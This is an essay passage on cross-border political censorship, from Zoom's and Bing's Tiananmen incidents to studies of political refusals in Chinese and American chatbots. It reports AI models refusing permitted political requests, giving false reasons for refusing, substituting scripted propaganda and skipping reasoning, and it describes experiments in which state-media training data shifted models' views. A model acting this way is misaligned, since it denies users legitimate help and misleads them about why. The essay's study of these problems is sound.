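In May 2020 the Chinese government told Zoom about planned online meetings to commemorate the Tiananmen Square massacre, said they were illegal in China, and demanded that Zoom end them and close the hosts' accounts. Zoom ended three of the four meetings it identified and suspended or closed five accounts, one in Hong Kong and four in the United States, according to Zoom's *Improving Our Policies as We Continue to Enable Global Collaboration* (2020). One of the accounts belonged to Humanitarian China, a San Francisco group whose meeting had drawn about 250 people, many of them from China, according to Marketplace's *Critics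 say Zoom is exporting Chinese censorship* (2020).

Part of Zoom's explanation was that it could see from network addresses that people in mainland China were attending, but could not remove them without ending the meeting for everyone. Despite Chinese demands, it left one session alone because nobody from the mainland was in it. This suggests that Zoom was trying to apply China's rules only to people in mainland China but lacked the tools to do so.

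But the missing tool doesn't explain why Zoom closed the accounts, since it could have left an account in California open whether or not it could block a guest in Shanghai. Zoom admitted that closing the accounts was a mistake and that it could have let the meetings continue, though with "significant repercussions". It reopened the accounts and promised that Chinese requests would no longer affect anyone outside the mainland.

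In December 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings* alleged that Jin and others had used fake accounts in dissidents' names to fabricate evidence that the meetings involved terrorism, violence or child pornography. Jin then allegedly used this evidence to persuade executives in the United States to shut the meetings down. Prosecutors later added six Chinese police officers and two internet regulators to the case and alleged that Jin had arranged for a New York dissident's meetings to run on a server with known delays, according to the Department's *Eight Chinese Government Officials Charged with Directing Employee*. All the defendants were still at large when the Department announced those charges, and no court has tested the evidence against them.

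If the allegations are true, some of Zoom's American staff thought they were enforcing their own company's rules. Because a ban on terrorism applies everywhere, a government that can fake a violation can get a worldwide removal without asking for one. This is a problem for supporters of a single standard too, because applying a worldwide rule correctly depends on the evidence the company accepts. After the charges, Zoom said that its American lawyers now had to approve its handling of every government request and that it had restricted its Chinese staff's access to its worldwide network.

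Zoom built country-level controls. According to Zoom (2021), when a government makes a valid request, the company can keep users in that country out of a meeting while everyone else continues. It notifies the host in advance and counts the request in its transparency report. If the host is in that country, Zoom may block the entire meeting.

This is a large improvement for a host in San Francisco but does little for people in China. Amnesty International UK accused Zoom of turning a blind eye to their repression (*China*, 2020). FIRE welcomed the promise not to close foreign accounts but warned that higher education would still suffer. If Zoom removes a student in Shanghai from an Ohio professor's seminar on Tiananmen, the professor and the other students lose a member of the class. A country-level block can keep a film or a chatbot's answer from people in one country without taking it from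 people elsewhere, but blocking someone from a conversation also deprives the participants in other countries of what that person would have said.

### Bing and "tank man"

On June 4, 2021, the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, people in the United States, Britain, Germany and Singapore searched Microsoft's Bing for pictures of "tank man", the unknown protester who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989. They got the message "There are no results for tank man", according to The Business Standard's *Microsoft says error led to no matching Bing images*. This was a false statement that no pictures were available, rather than a refusal to show them. The pictures were also missing from Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, which use Bing's results, according to 404 Media's *First Google Search Result for Tiananmen Square 'Tank Man' Is AI-Generated Selfie*.

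Microsoft blamed "an accidental human error" but did not say what the error was, according to WTOP's *Microsoft says tank man censorship due to human error* (2021). The Tank Man pictures were available again outside China by the next day. Senator Mitt Romney wrote to Microsoft to ask whether Chinese censorship had reached the United States. Microsoft traced the incident to "a team located in the US and China" in its reply, quoted in Feere's *Microsoft's Censorship of 'Tank Man'* (2021). The team's location is not evidence of an order from China.

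The explanation is believable but incomplete. The Hill reported that an ordinary Bing search for "tank man" still returned articles, and that other image searches about Tiananmen Square still returned pictures. A company that meant to hide the massacre from Americans would have been more thorough. But Bing does censor its results in China, and the date is suspicious. I suspect somebody applied a rule meant for China to the whole world, which would have spread Chinese censorship by accident.

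Bing had also drawn criticism in 2009, when the columnist Nicholas Kristof found that a search for "Tiananmen" in English led to accounts of the protests, while results for the same search in the simplified characters used on the mainland didn't mention them, eWeek reported. Microsoft blamed an error that time too, according to *Setting Bing's Broken Record Straight* by GreatFire, a group that tracks Chinese censorship.

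In December 2021, six months after the "tank man" incident, researchers at the University of Toronto tested Bing more systematically. Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022) examined autosuggestions, the searches Bing offers as someone types. The researchers collected 97,698 names in English letters and 7,186 in Chinese characters from widely read Wikipedia articles. They entered each name three ways: without its last letter, complete, and followed by a space. They counted a name as censored in a region if Bing never suggested it there, even though Bing's own data recorded at least 35 searches for it in that region over six months.

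Researchers found that Bing censored names in every setting they tested, including English and Chinese searches for the United States and Canada. After names connected with pornography and other erotic material, the largest group was Chinese leaders, dissidents and other people politically sensitive in China. In one comparison, 30 of 32 censored names belonged to this group, as did 11 of 120 uncensored names, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Bing accused of censoring searches for Chinese politicians*.

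A missing suggestion matters much less than a missing result, since users can still type the full name. Some of the omissions weren't political. Bing would not suggest Dick Cheney, presumably because of a crude filter on his first name. But an obscenity filter doesn't explain why dissidents' names were missing, and Citizen Lab used statistical tests to rule out chance. The tests can't show whether anyone at Microsoft intended this. They do suggest that the company had trouble limiting its Chinese rules to China, which makes it harder to treat "tank man" as an isolated mistake.

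### What the human-rights test settles

None of these cases comes close to meeting Article 19's demands for a clear law, a permitted aim and no more restriction than necessary.

| Case | Legal basis | Likely purpose | Who lost the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Red Dawn* | None known | Avoid offending China | Audiences everywhere |
| *Patriot Act* | A very broad law | Protect the crown prince | Viewers in Saudi Arabia |
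| LinkedIn profiles | Broad rules and official pressure | Hide sensitive material | Users in China |
| Zoom accounts | None outside mainland China | Stop commemorations | Hosts and guests in several countries |
| Bing "tank man" | None outside China | None, if it was an error | Users in many countries |

Zoom's case fails the test most clearly. No Chinese law could justify closing an account in California, and the UN Human Rights Committee would not accept that a peaceful memorial threatens public order. The Saudi demand also fails, but the UN's guidance for companies leaves room both for what Netflix did and for refusing and letting Saudi Arabia block the whole service.

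*Red Dawn* is harder to judge by this test. Article 19 limits what governments may do, and a studio is free to decide who invades America in its film. If the writers had chosen North Korea in the first draft for creative reasons, the film could have been identical and nobody would have had grounds to complain. Under the test, Chinese officials can be condemned for pressing the filmmakers, but it is hard to show that the filmmakers owed anyone a Chinese villain. A chatbot developer has less excuse for guessing what a government wants, because its users have asked a question and have a right to seek the answer.

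An accident doesn't meet the test either, because no government restricted Bing's users in Ohio or Berlin. Microsoft was still responsible for the software, and since it knows its filters have affected users outside their intended region before, it should check them before the next anniversary.

Some cuts may fail the test without being political in this section's sense. Chinese censors commonly remove same-sex kisses, and they had several scenes about Freddie Mercury's sexuality cut from *Bohemian Rhapsody*. These cuts don't make any official look better. A censor would say they protect public morals, which is a permitted aim, and many Chinese viewers might agree. But the Committee doesn't accept a moral rule based on a single tradition, and it would probably reject this one. A developer that fits its model to local opinion might still make the same cuts, and could truthfully say that no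 government had asked for them.

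## Political restrictions measured in AI models, at home and abroad

Under China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, companies that run public chatbots must restrict political answers. Researchers have since measured what Chinese models refuse to answer and have found some of the same refusals in American models.

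### What China requires of public AI services

Article 4 of the Measures requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". According to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Article 4 also bans content that incites subversion or separatism, undermines national unity or social stability, or harms the nation's image. The ban isn't limited to falsehoods, since an accurate account of a massacre could harm a nation's image.

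Article 17 covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which describes almost any popular chatbot. Before opening such a service to the public, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In 2024, 238 services completed the process. Companies must also use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it.

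The regulator leaves companies to work out which answers are acceptable, then checks the results. Its teams have audited models to see whether they give a high rate of "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis that Pan and Xu quote. During a 2025 campaign, the CAC reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved the software that blocks sensitive content. Officials therefore press companies about training data as well as filters. A developer guessing what an auditor will call appropriate has the same reason to censor too much as a Hollywood studio guessing what Beijing will dislike.

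### What Chinese models refused, and what they got wrong

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four Chinese and five American, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They based the questions on events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. For nearly every model, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

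When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models, versions of GPT and Llama 2, refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

The researchers counted short answers containing phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know" as refusals. This method matched human judgments more than 90 percent of the time. But it does not distinguish honest refusals from claims of ignorance, even though a claim of ignorance can mislead the user.

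They also counted answers that missed the essential facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to include the facts that she is a journalist and was arrested. DeepSeek failed this test about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for OpenAI's models. BaiChuan's rate of 8.3 percent was within OpenAI's range, so the two groups differ less clearly in errors than in refusals.

Some of the errors were obviously political. One Chinese model, asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, replied that no official information in China identified him as one, and added that everyone should obey the law. Another, asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and said the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law".

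A third model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The model probably made this up because its training data contained little about Liu, as a censor would have no obvious reason to want that answer. Censorship may still have caused the error indirectly, by removing pages the model would have learned from.

### Does missing training data explain the refusals?

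Decades of censorship have left gaps in the Chinese-language web, so a model trained on it could be evasive about Tiananmen Square even if no developer taught it to be. Pan and Xu tested this explanation by asking the same questions in English. If gaps in Chinese text were the main cause, a Chinese model should answer much more freely in English, because English text on these subjects is plentiful.

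The models refused somewhat more in Chinese. But the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models, so missing Chinese text can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't prove that the regulations explain the rest, because Chinese developers may also choose different English text, and post-training in one language can affect answers in another.

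A second comparison used 30 less sensitive questions from the set of 145, on subjects for which the censored search engine Baidu returned information. Chinese models refused these far less often, and their gap with the American models narrowed. Poor technology or general caution should have produced refusals here too, so this is decent evidence that the restrictions follow what the government considers sensitive.

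The release dates also fit regulation as an explanation, though the evidence is weak. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, was the only one released before the Measures took effect. But it also had academic origins, which might explain equally well why it refused less. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important factor but say their study doesn't establish cause.

The researchers sent their questions through APIs, and the consumer apps may be stricter. In manual tests, Ernie Bot responded to some questions by suggesting a change of topic, then deleted the conversation from the user's history.

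### Restrictions inside a downloaded model

People elsewhere can avoid a restriction imposed by a filter on a company's servers by running the model themselves, but a restriction in the model's trained parameters, or weights, is present in every copy. DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download in January 2025, which made it possible to check whether its restrictions were in the weights.

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 still restricted its answers about Chinese politics when people ran it privately, without the company's own filters. The researchers gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o on subjects that Chinese censors had deleted from the web. They discarded any question that other models flagged as harmful, and kept 10,030 to which R1 gave a restricted answer.

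The researchers selected these questions because of the results they produced, so the collection can't show how often R1 restricts its answers. To measure that, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 restricted all 30 answers on 66 of the topics. Its lowest rate was two-thirds, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrialization campaign.

Only 2.7 percent of the restricted answers in the main collection were refusals, so a study that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the restriction. In the other restricted answers, R1 substituted a standard passage favorable to China. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China's "sacred territory since ancient times" and predicted reunification under the Communist Party.

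R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but when it gave a restricted answer, it skipped this step and went straight to a scripted statement. This suggests that it was trained on approved answers, because a model that had only picked up the official view from its general training data would presumably still write out reasoning that led to that view.

DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, gave restricted answers to only 13 percent of the same questions. V3 contributed to R1's training, so the two probably learned from much of the same text, which suggests that the large difference came from post-training. Outsiders haven't seen DeepSeek's post-training examples, so they can't tell whether the company intended R1 to be so much stricter.

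### Changing only the country

Comparing a Chinese model with an American one always mixes the effects of law with those of data, skill and company taste. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) avoided much of this problem by changing only the country in a request. A prompt asking for help with a lawful petition might name two Chinese cities, two cities in a democracy, or two invented towns such as Kingsport and Fairhaven. The table shows how often models refused the 216 political prompts in English.

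| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. It refused to help with petitions in Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels.

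General caution can't explain this, because the same model helped with the same activity elsewhere. The experiment shows that naming China causes refusals, but not how the models learned to react that way. The refusal count also includes blocks by a provider's filter, so some of the effect may come from outside the model.

They also varied whether the user supported or opposed the government, and whether she wanted to organize other people or just research and write alone. The refusal rates for the four Chinese models, averaged over all three kinds of place, were as follows:

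| User's position | Research or write alone | Organize others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could lead people to act together. Similarly, the models refused to help organize a rally for the government more often than they refused to help one person write against it. But they still refused 42 percent of the requests for help with individual criticism, which suggests that they restrict more than the human censors did.

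When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests, three of the four Chinese models correctly labeled solitary criticism about 95 percent of the time, so the models don't seem to have confused it with organizing. The fourth, Doubao, sometimes refused even to classify. A developer worried about an audit might well prefer an overly broad restriction, but harm-avoidance training that generalized too far could have the same effect.

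The gap between requests about China and requests about a democracy was also smaller in Chinese, at about 20 points compared with about 62 in English. Part of the reason is that the models more often evaded requests in Chinese without openly refusing. In 23 percent of political answers in Chinese, against 2 percent in English, they sent users to official channels or hedged until the answer was useless. Counting those evasions as failures to help widened the gap again, though not to its English size. A Chinese speaker may therefore get an answer that looks cooperative but doesn't help them organize a petition.

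A broader comparison in the same study was much less conclusive. Relative to other harmful requests of similar severity, Chinese models seemed to single out political requests more than American models did. But the difference could easily have arisen by chance, and it disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were excluded. Claims about "Chinese models" as a group depend heavily on which models are tested and which models they are compared with.

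The word "China" also affected the American models' answers. Nearly all their refusals concerned requests to organize people in China, and the published averages imply that they refused roughly 45 percent of those requests. No Chinese regulator required these refusals. They may have been meant to protect the user, since the prompts came from someone claiming to be an ordinary citizen, and organizing even a peaceful protest in Guangzhou can be dangerous. The user gets no help whether the cause is regulation or excessive caution, but a developer could fix excessive caution without defying any government.

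### What newer Chinese models give users abroad

Newer versions have replaced many of the models in these studies. Pan and Xu tested mostly models from 2023, and DeepSeek has since replaced R1. The more recent *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether models will write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media.

A model might do well on such a test because it detects propaganda, or because it avoids politics altogether. To tell which, the researchers also asked for posts based on 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 factual statements critical of China, such as the army's violent suppression of the 1989 protests. They asked in English, using four wordings. The table shows how often seven of the models wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

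| Model | Uncontroversial facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

The test does not include a comparison set of equally harsh facts about other countries, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 18-point fall could reflect ordinary caution about controversial subjects. Such caution is a poor explanation for DeepSeek V4 Flash's 78-point fall, especially since that model wrote posts promoting state-media claims 67 percent of the time.

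Kimi K3 provides rare direct evidence of a filter separate from the model. Moonshot's API returned an error for 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China, so the company's software blocked them regardless of what the model would have written. These errors account for about a third of Kimi's failures to produce a post. The prompts were in English and sent through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, so the filter isn't limited to users in China.

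GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the encouraging exception, since it treated criticism of China much as Google's models did. A Chinese developer can evidently offer a model abroad that will state these facts in English, but the result doesn't show what Z.ai's users inside China would get.

### Critical flyers, requested from Australia

Most people outside China don't use Chinese chatbots, so American models' refusals matter more to them. The Oversight Board looked for such refusals in March 2026 by querying ten models from a network address in Australia. It used Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which ran the models mostly on machines in the United States, and switched off the services' optional safety filters.

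The Board chose five countries that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five jurisdictions that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). It picked four targets in each: a leader by name, a high office, an institution and the government in general. It made seven requests about each target and repeated each request five times. After technical failures, 13,524 responses remained.

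| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| A critical protest flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| A yes-or-no political opinion | 41% | 41% |
| An argument for violence, or violent satire | 94% | 92% |

Only the flyers and limericks show a meaningful difference. After allowing for variation between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a model refusing them were about 8.6 times higher for restrictive countries. The plausible range is about 3 to 27, so it is much clearer that the odds are higher than by how much. The Board also counted an uncritical limerick as a refusal, because the user had asked for satire.

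The averages hide very different models. These are the rates for flyers and limericks in eight of the ten.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

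Google's two models behaved quite differently, so a company's general policy can't be the whole cause. The two DeepSeek models were only slightly stricter than Llama by this measure, but they stood out when the Board asked for opinions about China's leaders and institutions. DeepSeek-V3 favored the authorities every time it gave an opinion, and R1 did so 84 percent of the time.

Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern well. It strongly protects speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5 percent for the other permissive places. Taiwanese law can't explain this, but the model may refuse more political requests about Taiwan because it associates the place with a dangerous dispute. The Board's Taiwan figures for several other models don't match its overall results, apparently because its table lists them under the wrong model names,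 but the Claude Sonnet figures do match.

Some models also contradicted their stated reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to make a flyer against President Erdoğan on the grounds that it couldn't target any political figure, "regardless of country", but it made all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. When users asked about Xi Jinping, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it didn't produce material attacking world leaders, but it produced such material every time for requests about the leaders of the five permissive places.

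The Board rightly warns that a model's explanation is poor evidence of why it refused. The rules it cited were probably just plausible text generated to accompany a refusal. A user who believed them would still wrongly conclude that the company treats all leaders alike. The developer may not have intended to mislead users, but once it has read the Board's results, it can no longer claim to be unaware of the problem.

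### Fear of the law, or concern for the user?

The Board suggests that models may be extending repressive laws to people those laws don't cover, such as a demonstrator in Brisbane who can't get help with a flyer against the Saudi government. Some support comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which refused a flyer about the Thai king because it could not "violate lèse-majesté laws", although Australia has no such law.

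But the flyer prompt began with a statement such as "There is a protest in Thailand," from which a model could reasonably infer that the user was in Thailand and might go to prison. The requests came from an Australian network address, but the prompt didn't show this. Most models refused limericks less often than flyers, as one would expect if the risks of a protest partly explained the refusals.

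The answers to the opinion questions show the same pattern. When models said there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57 percent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for permissive governments. Models that told users not to protest didn't necessarily praise the regime. Llama 4 Maverick advised against protest in answers about all five restrictive countries, but whenever it gave an opinion on whether to support those countries' authorities, it said no.

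A better test would put the protest in Brisbane and change only the government it was against. If the models still refused to write flyers against the Saudi government but not the British one, concern for the user's safety would be a much weaker justification for the refusals. The Board's prompts were also all in English, and it didn't vary the user's location, so its study can't show how the models would respond to someone in Bangkok.

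Whatever the cause, excessive caution has a political effect. An American company's model may refuse to write a flyer for a Thai exile in Australia, which suits the Thai government even though it never contacted the company. Under the human-rights test for restrictions on speech, the exile's case is easy because no Australian law forbids the flyer. For a user in Bangkok, a warning about the risks in Thailand would protect her nearly as well as a refusal and would leave the decision to her.

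### State media in the training data

Models can favor a government without refusing anything. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced one way this happens. They collected more than 700,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected, including newspaper stories written from government scripts and items from a Communist Party study app. They then searched for long stretches of the same wording in CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers can use to train models.

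Matches appeared in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language part of the collection, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning certain leaders and political institutions, as many as 24 percent matched. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other websites had copied the wording. Removing those sites from training data would therefore leave most of this material in.

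Companies rarely disclose what they train on, so the researchers tested commercial models indirectly. They gave the models the first ten words of phrases distinctive of state media, and the models correctly supplied the next ten between 3 and almost 10 percent of the time, at least as often as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. The models were almost certainly trained on the material, although memorizing a phrase doesn't show that it changed the views they express.

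To test the effect on opinions, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open model that had seen little Chinese, extra training on different kinds of Chinese text. After just 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on similar subjects and ordinary web text had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. A version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy, while one trained on the same amount of ordinary web text still answered that it is an autocracy.

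This is stronger evidence of cause than the comparisons between companies, because the researchers changed the training data themselves and watched the answers change. But the experiment is not very realistic, because Llama 2 is a small, old model, and commercial developers mix such articles into far more text and then add extensive post-training.

The next experiment therefore asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favorable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50 percent, the rate expected by chance.

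An AI judge found the same tendency in four commercial models, at rates from 69 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88 percent for the larger Claude Opus. Questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites gave similar results. The models in the main experiments are now old, but the researchers got the same overall result when they repeated several of the tests on the newest models available at publication.

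Finally, they looked at 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, asking in the national language tended to produce answers more favorable to the government than asking in English did. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little, or were slightly more critical in the national language. This part of the study found only a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways.

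Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been mostly unintentional, and their evidence fits that view. The evidence doesn't show that the more favorable answers are false. An answer in Chinese could begin with the fall in poverty and one in English with the jailing of dissidents, and both could be accurate. But a user can't tell how much of the difference comes from what Chinese people think and how much from what their government allowed them to publish.

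### How restrictions spread by accident

State media in one language can influence a model's answers in others. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on scripted articles in the simplified characters used in mainland China, its answers also became more favorable to Beijing in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, and in Japanese. The effect probably spread because languages that share characters also share some of the pieces a model breaks text into. A reader in Tokyo could therefore get an answer influenced by Chinese propaganda that wasn't aimed at Japan.

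Post-training can spread a restriction from one subject to another. Naseh and colleagues added a few of R1's restricted answers about Taiwan to 1,000 training examples meant to teach a small model to reason. With ten added, the model restricted 82 percent of its answers to new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it restricted 95.5 percent. As they added more, the model also restricted more of its answers on other sensitive Chinese subjects, which the added examples didn't cover. It also began skipping its reasoning on some ordinary science questions.

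The experiment used Qwen, a Chinese model that may already have tended to avoid these subjects, so it would be more convincing with an American model. Still, it is a warning to any developer that hopes to comply with a narrow law through post-training, because a few dozen examples about one king could make a model evasive about monarchy in general. Standard tests wouldn't reveal the problem, since the model's scores in mathematics and science hardly fell.

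Restrictions can also block harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription nearby praises Mao Zedong. A tourist who got this refusal would not suspect a political reason.

A developer can correct a filter much more quickly than the model itself, so it would help to know which one produced a refusal. To tell them apart, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages, and sorted the refusals into three kinds. They attributed two kinds, error messages and identical, repeated replies, to filters, and the third, refusals in varied wording, to the model's training.

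Error messages are good evidence of a filter, as with Kimi K3. Identical replies are less reliable evidence, because R1 sometimes gives the same stock apology when it runs on a private machine with no filter. Running the model privately is the better check when its weights are public.

Noels and colleagues also looked for silent omissions by noting facts about a person that most models mentioned and one left out. They found refusals or omissions in models from every region. These mostly suited the developer's home audience, and for some developers they were much more common when the politician was from their own country. This pattern is consistent with developers responding to pressure at home. But the researchers caution that they usually couldn't tell whether the omissions were intentional, and their method can't detect the omission of a fact that most models leave out.

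A company that builds a product on another developer's model may inherit restrictions without knowing it. Pan and Xu mention concerns of this kind about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen. But restrictions don't always carry over. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on R1's output, and they restricted at most 0.3 percent of their answers to the 10,030 questions that R1 had failed. A company can't tell from a model's benchmark scores or country of origin whether it has restrictions like R1's, so it would have to test the model with political questions, such as ones about Taiwan.

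## The disclosure duties that followed earlier disputes

Outsiders discovered most of the known political restrictions in AI models by testing the models, because developers seldom announce them. Film distributors and internet companies used to be just as quiet, but they now disclose more, usually because somebody caught them making a change and complained. The law requires very little of this disclosure. Most of it rests on agreements among companies or on a single company's policy, which the company can drop.

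### Labels on altered films

United States law once required labels on some altered films. In the 1980s, distributors began using computers to color black-and-white films, which infuriated many directors. The National Film Preservation Act of 1988 created a National Film Registry of important films. Anyone who distributed a "materially altered" version of one had to label it with a notice that it had been altered without the participation of its director, screenwriter and other creators. Morse explains in *Rewards Without Rights* (1992) that the Librarian of Congress took "materially altered" to mean colorization, fundamental changes to theme, plot or character, and any cut of more than 5 percent of the running time. *Casablanca* joined the Registry in 1989. Warner's West German version, with about a fifth of the film missing, would have met that definition, but the law didn't apply in West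 Germany.

The rule covered only about a hundred films, and Morse knew of no artist who had sued under it. The Librarian, James Billington, didn't think he was in a position to define a material alteration. In June 1992 Congress replaced the act with one that required no label.

Directors and screenwriters then pushed for a label on every altered film. The U.S. Senate's *Film Disclosure Act of 1995* would have required a card at the start reading "This film is not the version originally released". The card would also have given the minutes and seconds cut and named the director and screenwriter who objected. This label was much closer to what the Monty Python judges had in mind than ABC's bare statement that it had edited the program.

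But the distributor would have needed a label only if the director, the screenwriter or, for changes to the images, the cinematographer objected. The Directors Guild presented the bill as consumer protection in testimony printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Copyright term, film labeling, and film preservation legislation* (1996). Yet viewers would not have been told about the cuts if the director didn't mind them or didn't answer the distributor's letter within 30 days. The bill would at least have stopped distributors from paying directors not to object, by capping the payment for a waiver at one dollar.

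The card also had no space for the distributor's reason, so a viewer could have learned that nine minutes were missing but not that a government had wanted them cut. The bill covered only changes made after a film's first paid showing, so it would not have applied to *Red Dawn*, whose makers replaced the Chinese invaders before its release.

Studios and video stores feared that the card would make their films look inferior, and they had already jointly committed to a milder label in 1993. It read "This film has been modified from its original version", usually followed by a line saying it had been formatted to fit a television. When the video stores' trade association checked the 40 most-rented videos in May 1995, it found that 90 percent complied.

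Directors complained that another label, "edited for content", implied that sex or violence had been removed, when the distributor might have cut a family film to make room for commercials. Most older films carried no label. No version of the disclosure bill became law, so the studios wrote the familiar label at the start of videocassettes themselves.

### Microsoft's promise

On December 30, 2005, Microsoft shut down the blog of Zhao Jing, a well-known Chinese commentator, for readers everywhere. *Microsoft Censors Internet Writer at Chinese Government's Request* (2006), by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, cites two press reports that quote the same Microsoft manager. In one, she attributed the shutdown to a request from the Chinese authorities, and in the other to a breach of the company's code of conduct. At the time, Microsoft told visitors to blogs it had shut down only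 that the content was unavailable, according to Fox News' *Microsoft Sets New Policies on Blog Shutdowns*.

A month later, Microsoft (2006) announced a policy that included most of what supporters of narrow compliance now ask of AI developers. Microsoft would block a blog for a government only after receiving a legally binding notice, and only in the country that issued the notice. It would also tell users that the blog was blocked because of a government restriction. This was one company's choice, but a good one, and it required Microsoft to build a way to block a page in a single country.

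But the policy still let Microsoft remove anything that broke its terms of use, and Microsoft didn't promise to tell users when a government had pointed out the breach. An official who wanted a post removed could therefore report it as a violation of Microsoft's rules. Microsoft told Congress that most of its removals of blogs in China were of this kind. Many probably had nothing to do with politics, since the company's examples were racism, bigotry and pornography, but nobody outside the company could check.

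Sixteen years later, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital-rights group, found that governments and companies across the industry still rarely notify users when a government's complaint leads to a removal under a company's own rules. These users can't challenge the complaint and may not know that a government is watching them.

### What Congress learned about the notices

Microsoft, Google, Yahoo and the network-equipment maker Cisco appeared before two House subcommittees on February 15, 2006. The hearing record, published as the House Committee on International Relations' *The Internet in China* (2006), shows that a truthful notice can disclose little.

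Google had just launched google.cn, which showed a notice on every filtered page. Representative James Leach asked how the company knew what to filter. Elliot Schrage, Google's head of public affairs, answered that its license referred to Chinese law in general and did not list banned sites. So Google had put a computer in China, run searches on it, and noted which sites the government's firewall blocked. Leach replied that Google had studied and adopted the "worst practices".

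Google's notice on google.cn cited local law, but Google itself had inferred what the law was supposed to cover. Users could not learn this from the notice, or tell which sites the government had banned and which ones Google had guessed the government would want removed.

Representative Christopher Smith, who chaired the hearing, argued that a half-truth is worse than no information. Schrage admitted that he had no answer. One possible answer is that a half-truth does less damage when readers know that something is missing, and Google's notice was meant to tell them. But the notice didn't help much when someone searched for Tiananmen Square and got pictures of smiling tourists, because it gave no indication of what the missing pictures showed.

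When Smith asked how often the Chinese police had demanded information about Yahoo's users, the company could not give a number. Michael Callahan, its general counsel, replied that he understood Chinese law to prohibit disclosing those records.

### A bill that would have covered informal pressure

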